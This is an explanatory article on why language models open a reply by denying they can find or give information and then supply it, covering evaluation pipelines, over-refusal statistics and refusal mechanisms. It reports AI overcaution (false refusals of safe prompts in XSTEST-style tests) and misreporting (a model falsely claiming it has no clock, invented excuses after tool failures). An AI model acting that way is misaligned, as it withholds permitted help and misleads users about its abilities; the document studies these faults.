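# Refusal-then-answer replies: why a language model may say it cannot find information and then produce it

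## What happens when a model denies and then answers

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply. The reply opens with a statement that the model cannot find, does not know or will not give some information, then provides it a sentence or two later. This is a refusal-then-answer reply, and its first part is the opening denial.

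In a constructed example, a user pastes several hundred pages of essays about startups into a chat. Somewhere in the middle is an unrelated sentence: the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The user asks what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, according to the text. The model replies that the essays unfortunately do not give a definite answer, then adds that one passage does mention the city and quotes the sentence.

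The planted sentence and the wording of the denial come from Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. In the 2023 test it describes, the company's model Claude 2.1 often produced the denial instead of the sentence. The original question was about the "most fun" thing to do, while the planted sentence was about the "best" thing. The constructed example uses "best" in both places, so a mismatch in wording cannot explain the denial.

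Such a reply raises the questions of why a model writes a denial that its next sentence disproves, and whether an evaluation counts the reply as a success, a failure or a refusal. These questions need separate answers, because a model could find the information every time and still score zero for its denials.

A reply fits the definition only if it contains both the denial and the answer that follows it, and the answer gives what the user asked for, not a substitute. If a model declines and answers only when the user asks again, neither reply fits.

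Researchers have no common label for this behaviour. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) use a similar term, "partial refusal", in *XSTEST*, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. One of their examples is a reply that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there. But the term is broader than refusal-then-answer because it includes any mixture of refusal and compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still classifies replies by the same scheme.

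Other recent papers disagree about how to classify such a reply. Suppose a model says "I cannot answer that from the text" and then quotes the answer. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, would count this as a refusal despite the quotation, because they count any reply in which a sentence states that the assistant cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. The judging instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reserve the label for replies with none of the requested information, so this reply would count as compliance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, would also classify it as compliance. They observed that models often announce a refusal and then respond anyway, so they label each reply by the content it provides. Two papers could therefore report different refusal rates for identical text.

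### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in everything so far, the user's message as well as its own unfinished reply, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. With $q$ for the prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

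$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This scheme is called autoregressive generation. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach and notes that it forces a model to commit to its decisions in sequence. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) write in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* that "once a token is drawn the model cannot revise it".

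Now split the reply into a denial $d$ and an answer $a$. The formula becomes

$$p(d, a \mid q) = p(d \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, d).$$

A refusal-then-answer reply is common only if both factors are fairly large. The prompt has to make the denial a likely opening, and the answer has to remain likely after the denial. The formula does not require the denial and the answer to agree. The denial becomes part of the input to every later step and may make further excuses more probable, but that input also contains the essays, including the sentence about Dolores Park. A model that has opened with a denial can contradict it or apologise for it, but in an ordinary reply it cannot remove the denial.

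Some language models, however, can revise what they have already written. Gat and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to return to a fixed window of recent tokens and replace some of them, and measured relative gains of 5 to 10 percent on common benchmarks. Text diffusion models go further and refine a whole block of text at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from Google DeepMind, in which every token of the block can change at every step, so later words can influence earlier ones. But the model adds each finished block to the prompt before starting the next, so a denial in the first block would remain while the model wrote the second.

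Most frontier systems are still autoregressive, according to Engels and colleagues, and most are also reasoning models, which write a working text, the chain of thought, before the visible reply. The model cannot delete anything in the working text either, but developers can keep that text in a separate field. A model might write there that the essays contain no answer, keep looking, find the sentence about the park, and then open the visible reply with the sandwich, so the user would see no denial. It could just as well settle on a cautious opening in the working text and carry it over into the reply.

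### What instruction tuning adds

Developers build a chat model in stages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's widely used software for running models, explains that training on a huge corpus of text first produces a "base" model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on conversations, called instruction tuning, then makes the model follow requests. Some of the replies in these conversations decline the request. The chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as the guide stresses, but the continuation now looks like an assistant's reply.

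Refusals and abstentions have different causes. A refusal is a statement that the model will not or cannot do what the user asked, and developers often train models to refuse for safety. Röttger and colleagues recount that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI then had to train later versions to refuse them. In an abstention, the model declines because the information is missing or the model is unsure.

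A language model can learn to say it does not know from examples that another model was prompted to write. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft model, includes a prompt for generating such examples. The prompt contains a question and a note that the model may well know the answer, with instructions to write the reply of a model that does not know and would rather admit this than guess. These examples give the trained model phrases for saying that it does not know. For a related purpose, Anthropic included long-document cases in Claude 2.1's training data where the correct behaviour was not to answer, because the document contained too little information to justify an answer.

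The denial in the Dolores Park example is an abstention, because the reason given is missing information in the text rather than a rule against answering. It is also a false refusal, the usual term for a refusal or abstention on a question that the model should have answered. The habit of abstaining is useful. If the essays contained nothing about San Francisco, the same opening sentence would be the best reply, and without the habit, a model might invent a tourist tip and attribute it to the essays.

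### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The example is based on *Needle In A Haystack*, a test that the developer Greg Kamradt published in November 2023. The tester places a random fact or statement, the needle, inside a long text, the haystack, and asks the model to retrieve it (Kamradt, 2023). The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths. A second language model can judge the replies. Kamradt ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4 and, two weeks later, on Claude 2.1, which accepts 200,000 tokens of input, or around 500 pages.

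The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own version, *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*. By default, it uses 15 text lengths between 10,000 and 120,000 tokens and places the needle at 15 positions in each, for a total of 225 prompts. The judging model receives the question about the needle but not the long text, and grades the reply on a scale taken from Kamradt, from 1 for an answer unrelated to the reference to 10 for a completely accurate one. The scale's descriptions cover omissions, inaccuracies and irrelevance, but not a reply that denies the answer and then gives it, so the judging model must decide how much, if at all, the denial lowers the score.

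Chroma, which builds search tools for AI applications, calls this test the most commonly used one for long contexts, but also a simple exercise in matching words. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), who introduced a harder set of long-context tasks called *RULER*, also say it measures only superficial understanding. Almost all of the 17 models they tested did nearly perfectly on the plain version and much worse on the harder tasks as the input grew.

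The needle test's simplicity makes it useful for studying denials. The tester put the needle in the text, so a model that says the text holds no answer is wrong, and the question is so easy that poor reasoning is unlikely to explain the error. However, Hsieh and colleagues ended each prompt with an answer prefix, opening words from which the model's reply had to continue, and they said this was in part to prevent refusals. Their near-perfect results show that models can retrieve a needle once someone else has written the start of the answer, but not how often the same models would have opened with a denial if they had begun the reply themselves.

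### From prompt to score

An evaluation turns many such replies into one number through a series of steps. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, argues that this number describes the whole series, not the model alone. The Dolores Park reply can pass or fail at almost any step.

The model first receives the prompt, which contains the essays, the question and any instructions. An instruction to use only the given text, and to say when the answer is missing, may make the model more likely to begin with a denial.

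A *chat template* then converts the prompt into the format used in the model's training, with special markers for where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Formats differ even between models with the same base, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message. Evaluators can also leave out the template. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates* shows that, in this common open-source testing program, the template and a system instruction at the start of the conversation are both options that the tester switches on. An answer prefix is also added at this step, as the beginning of the assistant's turn.

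The *generation cap* is the maximum number of new tokens the model can write in one reply during the evaluation. Verma defines the truncation rate as the share of replies that stop because they reach this cap, and reports that one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 0.08 to 93.18 percent when the cap was raised from 8 tokens to 1,024. A reasoning model's working text can use up tokens needed for the visible answer.

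A reply can end for reasons other than reaching the cap, and the programming interface for Claude reports the reason with each reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a natural end, the token limit and a stop sequence, which is a preset string that ends the reply when the model writes it. It also lists refusals, but that label comes from safety classifiers. A reply that denies in ordinary prose and then answers would normally be marked as a natural end.

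A badly chosen stop sequence can reduce a benchmark score to zero. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a cybersecurity benchmark whose published code stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 wrote a line break in its reasoning, before any answer, so every reply came out empty and the score was 0.0 percent. With the stop sequence removed and the reasoning allowed to finish, the score was 85.9 percent. The same rule would cause a less obvious error in the Dolores Park reply. If the model put its denial in a separate paragraph, the evaluation would receive the denial but not the quotation.

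The remaining text goes to the *scorer*, the rule, program or judging model that decides whether a reply is correct. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes the scorers available in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. One checks for the expected answer anywhere in the reply, another checks for it at the end by default, a third requires the whole reply to equal it, and a fourth has a second model judge the reply. If the expected answer is "Dolores Park", the first scorer passes the example and the third fails it. The second passes it only if the reply ends with those words, so adding a polite closing remark would make it fail.

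The last step is to average the scores. Scorers in Inspect come with a metric such as accuracy, which UK AISI describes as the percentage of scores that are correct. A reply that fails one of the text-matching scorers counts as 0.0 in the average, whatever the cause. Suppose a model quotes the needle in its replies to all 225 prompts in the grid, but puts a denial first in 45 of them. If the scorer marks those 45 wrong and the rest right, the model's accuracy is 80 percent, the same as if it had never found the needle in those 45 texts.

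## Which replies count, and how common they are

The figure of 45 denials in 225 replies is invented. To get a real figure, a researcher first has to decide which replies to count. The Dolores Park reply is an easy case, because the model says the text lacks something and then quotes it. In other replies, the model starts by denying something else, and some of those denials are still true after it answers.

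### What an opening can deny

An opening denial can be about the text, the model's knowledge, its tools, its willingness to help or its professional standing. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the opening denies | Opening | What follows | Does the answer contradict the opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | "The essays do not say what to do in San Francisco." | The sentence about Dolores Park | Yes |
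| The model knows it | "I don't know who designed that bridge." | The right engineer's name | Yes, unless the name was a lucky guess |
| The model has the means | "I can't look up today's exchange rate." | Today's rate, from a web search | Yes, but an old rate from training data would not |
| The model is willing | "I can't help you kill anything." | The command that ends a frozen program | Yes, if the opening refuses the request itself |
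| The model is qualified | "I'm not a doctor." | The usual treatment for a sprained ankle | No |

A claim that the text does not contain the information is the easiest denial to check, because its truth depends only on the text and not on the model's abilities. A correct quotation of the answer from the text shows that the claim is false.

"I don't know" is harder to refute because a later correct answer might be luck. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses two passes. In the first, the prompt allows the model to return "UNANSWERED" when it is uncertain. In the second, the model is given the questions it refused and told to answer every one, and most models then rarely refuse. A correct answer in the second pass suggests that the model could have answered the first time. But the refusal and the answer are in separate replies, so neither counts as a refusal-then-answer reply.

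Replies that deny having the means to do a task are familiar from older versions of ChatGPT. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives examples from undergraduates' chats, including replies stating that the model could not run code, could not browse, or did not "have real-time information on current tax rates in Canada". If that last reply had gone on to give an earlier year's rates, it would have been consistent, since a model can produce old figures without live data. The opening would have been false if a successful web search had followed it.

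A refusal is a statement about what the model will do, so giving the answer contradicts it even if the refusal contains no factual error. A professional disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" doesn't contradict the advice that follows, because it is true of every language model, however good the advice is. "I cannot give medical advice" is closer to a refusal, and a recommended dose in the next sentence would contradict it.

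### Borderline replies

A reply counts only if it opens with a statement that the model cannot or will not give the answer, whether or not that statement is true. Several common replies nearly meet this definition.

Suppose a user uploads a company's annual report and asks when the company began. The model says the report gives no date, then adds that the year was 1962, which it remembers from training. This reply does not count, because the model said only that the report lacks the date, not that it could not answer. The reply still would not count if the user had asked for the year according to the report, because a year from memory is not what the user asked for. Evaluators can find such replies awkward. The 1962 reply, for example, fits the descriptions of both a valid and an invalid refusal in a judging prompt from *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from company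 documents. Under that prompt, which covers cases where the documents lack the answer, a refusal is valid if it says the answer is not in the documents and invalid if it tries to answer from the model's own knowledge.

Replies also do not count if they say the requested information is unavailable and then give a substitute, such as last year's figure instead of this year's. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over 245 Korean policy documents, includes ten unanswerable questions to test whether the system declines or supplies figures for an adjacent year or region. The judge model's yes-or-no verdicts on this were unreliable, so the study separately labelled replies as refusals, hedges or answers.

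A labelled guess is usually a hedge, not a refusal-then-answer reply. In "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1847", the reader gets the answer and the doubt about it together. "I don't know. It was 1847" does count as refusal-then-answer. "I don't know, but my guess is 1847" lies between the two and is best treated as a hedge, because the word "guess" reconciles its two halves. A count that ignores this distinction could change a lot depending on the coding rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used one score that checks the first sentence for an abstention phrase and another that grades the whole reply.

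A model may also refuse one reading of a question and answer another. In the reply about killing time at the airport, which Röttger and colleagues got from Meta's Llama 2, the model first took "killing" literally and wrote "I cannot suggest or promote any harmful or illegal activities". It then listed ways to pass the time, which is what the user meant. The reply counts because the user asked one question, which the model first declined and then answered, even though declining to promote crime is consistent with suggesting ways to pass the time.

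The denial must also come before the answer, so a reply doesn't count if the model answers and then adds that it should not have done so. Some software depends on this order. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) detects refusals by comparing the beginning of a reply with a list of typical refusal openings. This method would treat a denial followed by an answer as a refusal, and an answer followed by a denial as a normal reply.

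Finally, a model may correct itself: "I can't find a figure for March. Looking again, page 40 gives it as 212." This counts if both sentences are in one reply and the model had page 40 from the start, even though the correction helps the reader. If the model found page 40 by searching between the two sentences, the denial was true when the model wrote it, so the reply counts only if the model had also denied being able to search.

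### Counts of mixed replies

No published study appears to have measured how often models say a text lacks the answer and then give the answer from that text. Researchers have instead counted broader groups of replies that mix refusal with compliance, mostly in safety tests.

The XSTEST results from 2023 are the best-known of these counts, though the models tested are now old. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another uses figurative language, and another asks about violence in video games. They added 200 unsafe prompts to expose models that comply with everything.

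Three of the authors labelled the replies by hand, with two labels for each prompt. They agreed on 93.8 to 98.4 percent of the replies, depending on the model, and settled the rest by discussion. A full refusal could include alternative suggestions as long as it did not answer the original question.

With its original system prompt, Meta's standing instructions to the model, Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 percent. Of the 25 prompts that used figurative language, it fully refused 12 percent and partially refused 68 percent, or 17 prompts. The airport question is one of these. Figurative prompts seem especially likely to produce such replies because the model can refuse the alarming literal reading and still answer the innocent one.

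Meta later removed the system prompt, partly in response to an early version of this research. Without it, full refusals fell by more than half, to 14 percent, but partial refusals fell only to 15.6 percent. In three of the ten types, partial refusals became more common. On questions with a safe context, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, they rose from 4 to 12 percent while full refusals fell from 96 to 60 percent. The model may have started giving both a refusal and an answer to some prompts it had previously refused outright.

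In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 340 safe prompts of twelve types. They called this version XSB and labelled the replies of four newer models by hand. The table shows both sets of results as percentages of safe prompts.

| Test | Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTEST (2023) | Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 |
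| XSTEST (2023) | Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| XSTEST (2023) | Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| XSTEST (2023) | Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| XSTEST (2023) | GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| XSB (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| XSB (2025) | Llama 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| XSB (2025) | Qwen2-VL | 23.4 | 4.0 |
| XSB (2025) | DeepSeek-Coder | 12.8 | 8.3 |

The XSB paper reports a total refusal rate for Qwen2-VL of 57.2 percent in its text but 27.4 percent in its table. The results for the separate prompt types are consistent with the lower figure.

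Partial refusals look rarer in the newer models, at 2.7 to 8.3 percent, but the two tests use different prompts and different labels. Yuan and colleagues used "partial refusal" for any reply that was hard to classify, including irrelevant answers and statements such as not knowing Harry Potter's passport number, as well as replies that refuse and then answer. The share of refusal-then-answer replies must therefore be lower than these figures, by an unknown amount. Both teams also chose prompts that tend to provoke false refusals, so neither set of rates describes ordinary use.

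Other papers use "partial" differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, even if it contains no refusal. Li and colleagues use the same term for a reply that completes a recognisable part of the task. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found partial compliance in 4 percent of the replies. They judge replies by their content, so the 17 percent they labelled full compliance could include refusal-then-answer replies.

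*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement to this behaviour. The researchers gave three models 900 questions that the accompanying images could not answer. A judging model marked every reply that contained both refusal language and a substantive attempt to answer. Such replies made up 1.6 to 2.4 percent of the total with no added instructions, and 0.8 to 9.1 percent with various instructions about when to refuse.

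The rate rose much further in some versions of the models that had received extra training to refuse such questions. The highest rate was in InternVL3-2B, a small model, where 33.2 percent of replies mixed refusal with an attempted answer. The same training had raised its refusal rate, measured without added instructions, from 13.9 to 83.9 percent. So mixed replies can be common in a model that refuses very often. But Suresh and colleagues did not record whether the refusal came before the answer. The questions were also unanswerable, so the refusal was correct and the attempted answer was the mistake, the reverse of the Dolores Park case.

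There is also evidence that a reply that opens with a refusal usually contains nothing else useful. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of tests for bias, searched replies for refusal phrases and included a reading of every match. In two datasets, 144 replies opened with such a phrase, and all of them were real refusals, with no usable rating and no reasoning. In four other replies, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. All the confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1, and the task was not to find a fact in a text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an answer normally follows an opening refusal.

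### False claims about tools

In January 2026, a user of an online forum described six occasions over ten days when Claude Opus 4.5 denied having access to a clock. When the user asked the time, the model replied that it had no real-time clock. But it could run commands on a Linux computer, as its system instructions stated, and the standard "date" command would have given it the time. In several of these conversations, the model ran the command and gave the answer after the user objected. The user stored a reminder for it to check the available tools before claiming an inability, but the denials continued, including one while they were discussing this problem.

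These reports are anecdotes from one person, who wrote down the failures but did not count the times the model simply checked the clock. They show that a model can falsely deny having the means to answer, and that a reminder did not reliably prevent this for this user, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. They also fall outside the strict definition, because the model gave the time in a later reply, after the user challenged it. The case would have qualified if the model had denied having a clock and then run the command unprompted in the same reply.

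There is little systematic evidence on false claims of inability. Li and colleagues sorted refusals of harmful requests by the reason given. Ethical reasons accounted for 70 percent and lack of capability for only 1 percent, a category that includes missing tools and missing knowledge as well as having no body or feelings. Models mostly decline harmful requests on moral grounds, so these figures offer little guidance about requests to read a clock or search a document.

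Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models tell the user when a tool fails. They built 1,024 test items in which the model had to call a tool and got an unusable result. In 14.10 percent of replies, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or declined with an invented excuse, such as a nonexistent policy or limit on its abilities. This figure combines both faults, so invented excuses alone could account for anything up to 14.10 percent. The combined rate fell to 0.87 percent when the prompt required the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. The tool never supplied the right answer, so none of these replies could have ended with it, but they show that a model may give a false reason for declining even when declining is correct.

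### Professional disclaimers

Disclaimers are the most thoroughly counted of these statements. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, but not advice to see a doctor. The rate was 26.3 percent for models from 2022, 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the beginning of the decline depends heavily on that model.

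Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Curbside Chatbots*, that disclaimers had not disappeared. They collected 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models. They described 19 cases, each written once as a clinician, once as a relative and once as the person affected, and asked what the model would recommend. In 11 percent of the replies, the model said that it was an AI, that it was not a doctor, or that it was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 14 percent when a relative or the person affected was asking and 6 percent when a clinician was. It was highest for questions about medication, at 21 percent.

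The rate varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 included a disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", in fewer than 2 percent of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91 percent. A newer model from the same developer, Qwen 3.8 Max, did so in at most 4 percent, regardless of who was asking. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or model generations.

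The rise from 0.97 to 11 percent between the two studies does not mean that disclaimers are returning. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its replies to mental health questions, whereas Flathers and colleagues found them in 4 to 24 percent, depending on who was asking. Differences in the questions, the definitions or the model version can evidently change the result greatly.

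Most of these disclaimers probably accompany advice rather than replace it. The replies that Flathers and colleagues collected named an average of about 14 treatments or other resources each, and the models recommended most of them. But neither study recorded where in the reply the disclaimer appeared. A reply that gives advice and then ends with "I'm not a doctor" counts toward these rates even though it did not open with a denial.

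## Why the reply opens with a denial

Researchers have evidence for several reasons why a model may wrongly say that a text lacks an answer. Training may have discouraged the model from making poorly supported claims. An internal signal may mark the subject as unfamiliar. The prompt may suggest that "none" is an acceptable answer. Or the model may give the text too little weight to find the sentence containing the answer.

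Several causes can act on a single reply, but they lead to different expectations about what follows the denial. The model can still give the answer if it has found it and is holding back, but otherwise it can only guess.

### Training against unsupported claims

The best-documented case is Claude 2.1, which Anthropic wrote about in December 2023. The company had trained the model on long documents to reduce mistakes and unsupported claims. By Anthropic's figures, Claude 2.1 gave 30 percent fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2.0 and wrongly said a document supported a claim a third to a quarter as often, but it scored 27 percent on the Dolores Park question.

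Anthropic tried to reproduce the problem with a different text, a US federal spending bill called the Consolidated Appropriations Act. It inserted a line in the middle that declared May 23rd "National Needle Hunting Day". Claude 2.1 found the line but was reluctant to say that the holiday was real. Its caution was understandable, since the holiday doesn't exist and a careful human reader might also take the line for a prank.

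As a control, Anthropic asked Claude 2.1 about a sentence that was already part of the Paul Graham essays used in the Dolores Park test. In it, Graham, an investor, recalls taking a snapshot of the website of his company, Viaweb, a few hours before the announcement that Yahoo was acquiring the company. Anthropic shuffled the essays so that this sentence appeared at different depths, then asked what the author did a few hours before the announcement. Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared, with no change to the prompt.

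Finally, Anthropic went back to the Dolores Park question and started the model's reply for it with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The model continued from there, and its score rose from 27 to 98 percent.

Anthropic believes that training data meant to reduce inaccuracies made Claude 2.1 less likely to answer from a sentence that seemed out of place. This explanation is an inference rather than a measurement, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a version of the model trained without that data. It also does not say whether the data was general or specific to long documents.

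The rise to 98 percent is strong evidence that the model could find the sentence. If both scores cover the same set of prompts, the model failed without the added words and succeeded with them on at least 71 percent of those prompts. There is weaker evidence that it failed because the sentence was out of place. The Viaweb question repeated its sentence almost word for word, whereas the San Francisco question used "most fun" where its sentence used "best". The model may have done better on Viaweb because the wording matched, because the sentence belonged in the document, or both.

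The added words also changed the task from answering the question to quoting the most relevant sentence. A model that would not state the most fun thing to do in San Francisco could still quote a sentence about it, because quoting a claim is a much weaker commitment than asserting it. Anthropic's figures for the control question, about Viaweb, are puzzling. It says the same words improved those results to between 90 and 95 percent, although the model had supposedly answered that question correctly at every position without them.

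Safety research offers better evidence that training text can cause false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* describes an experiment in which researchers trained base models on refusals of harmful requests, changing only the structure of the replies. When the training replies opened with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39 percent of the safe prompts in XSTEST. When the stock refusal came at the end, the model complied with 60 percent. When the researchers deleted the stock refusal and left only the reasons for refusing, it complied with 71 percent. On two sets of harmful requests, it complied with only 2 to 6 percent in all three conditions. Mistral 7B complied with 49, 60 and 75 percent of the safe prompts in the same three conditions.

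The researchers think a stock opening becomes attached to a surface cue, such as the words "blow up", and then appears whenever the cue does, even if the user wants to blow up a balloon. A similar process could attach "Unfortunately, the document does not say" to an odd-looking sentence in a long text. But this is an analogy, because the experiment did not include questions about documents.

### An internal signal of not knowing

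Researchers can partly observe how training changes what happens inside a model. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. Some patterns in these numbers, called directions, correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a mood. One tool for finding these directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list down into a few active "features" out of many thousands.

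Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

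One feature responded to familiar names, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to unfamiliar ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown, the nonexistent song "Turquoise Submarine", and Michael Jordan with his surname misspelled. The same two features responded this way for all four types of entity.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's numbers as it processed a question:

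$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the original list of numbers, $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. With the "unknown" direction added, the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. In one example, the push also caused a false denial by making the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers altered the model so that it could no longer write in that direction, refusals fell sharply.

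The pushes were strong, about twice the size of the model's own numbers, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so if a model said it had no information and then gave the right birthplace, the reply would have counted as a refusal.

The features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names were already in the base model, before any instruction tuning. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused this existing signal by teaching the model to refuse when a name is unfamiliar. They quote Google's report on Gemma 2, which says that the model's training data included examples meant to reduce fabrication by encouraging refusals.

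Models use attention to draw on earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. Pushing a model in the "unknown" direction also lowered the weight on the entity's name, especially in the components that look up facts about the entity. So a false signal of unfamiliarity may both trigger a denial and make the fact harder to recall.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Unless something suppresses it, a circuit (a chain of connected features) makes the model respond that it has too little information to answer. When the question is about someone familiar to the model, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the circuit and the model answers. Nothing suppresses it for the made-up name Michael Batkin, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated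 the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

If this account is right, the model will open with a denial whenever the signal for a known answer is too weak to switch off the default, even if it has no evidence that the answer is missing. However, in the natural errors that Anthropic reports, a name is familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model knows nothing else about the person, and the model then invents an answer. Too weak a signal for a fact the model does know would produce the opposite error, a false denial, but Anthropic gives no natural example of one.

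Both studies cover facts that a model recalls from training to answer short questions. Anthropic says that even for short prompts, its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that prompts of tens of words take hours of human work to analyse. The Dolores Park denial is different. Claude 2.1 surely had plenty of information about San Francisco, so a signal for familiar names would have favoured answering. If an internal signal caused that denial, it must have been about whether the essays answered the question, and neither study tested for such a signal.

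### Do all refusals share a mechanism?

If safety refusals and abstentions depend on the same internal mechanisms, safety training could also make a model more likely to say it does not know.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set about finding a phone number, for example, the target in one prompt might not exist, so the model should say it does not know. In another, the target might be real and private, so the model should refuse on safety grounds. Each of these two prompts has a control with nearly the same wording that the model should answer.

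For each kind of refusal, the researchers calculated the average change in the model's numbers between the control and the prompt it should refuse:

$$d = \text{average of } \big[h(\text{refusal prompt}) - h(\text{control})\big]$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. They then measured how closely the two resulting directions agree, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the layer where agreement was strongest, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

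The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls also distinguished knowledge refusals from theirs with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 percent.

Son and colleagues call this process "commit-then-specify". A shared signal first commits the model to declining, and the last layers then add the reason. In those layers, the shared direction favours words like "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Both steps happen before the model produces its first word, so the term does not describe a reply that declines in one sentence and gives the reason in the next.

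A model may settle on the reason it gives in an opening denial only after it has decided to decline. "The essays do not say" would then reflect the wording that best suits a question about a document more than the result of a search. This would fit the invented excuses that Sethi and Kenzhebayev found when tools failed. But the evidence comes from clear-cut cases, since Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts and answered both controls. They also did not test whether more safety training leads to more false claims of ignorance.

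A result from the same year seems contradictory at first. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, or the output of a line of code that can only produce an error. Models often answer these questions anyway. Du and Hu asked whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it and still answer.

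The study tested 11 models on sets of mathematics and code questions. A single direction, read before the model wrote anything, separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random impossible question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing. This direction had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the direction for safety refusals. The models had information that a question was impossible, but it did not activate their trained refusal behavior. The samples examined for plain refusals contained essentially none.

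The researchers could still change behaviour by amplifying the signal. In the models and question sets where this worked best, whether the reply treated the question as invalid changed 33 to 52 percentage points more often when they pushed along the direction than when they pushed in a random one.

The two papers' cosines measure different things. Son and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.79 by comparing two sets of prompts that models refuse. Du and Hu got 0.087 by comparing prompts that models refuse with prompts they mostly answer, after removing whatever the answerable questions had in common. Without that step, their average cosine was 0.24. The two papers can both be right. Refusals resemble one another inside the model, but having the information that a question is unanswerable does not by itself make the model refuse.

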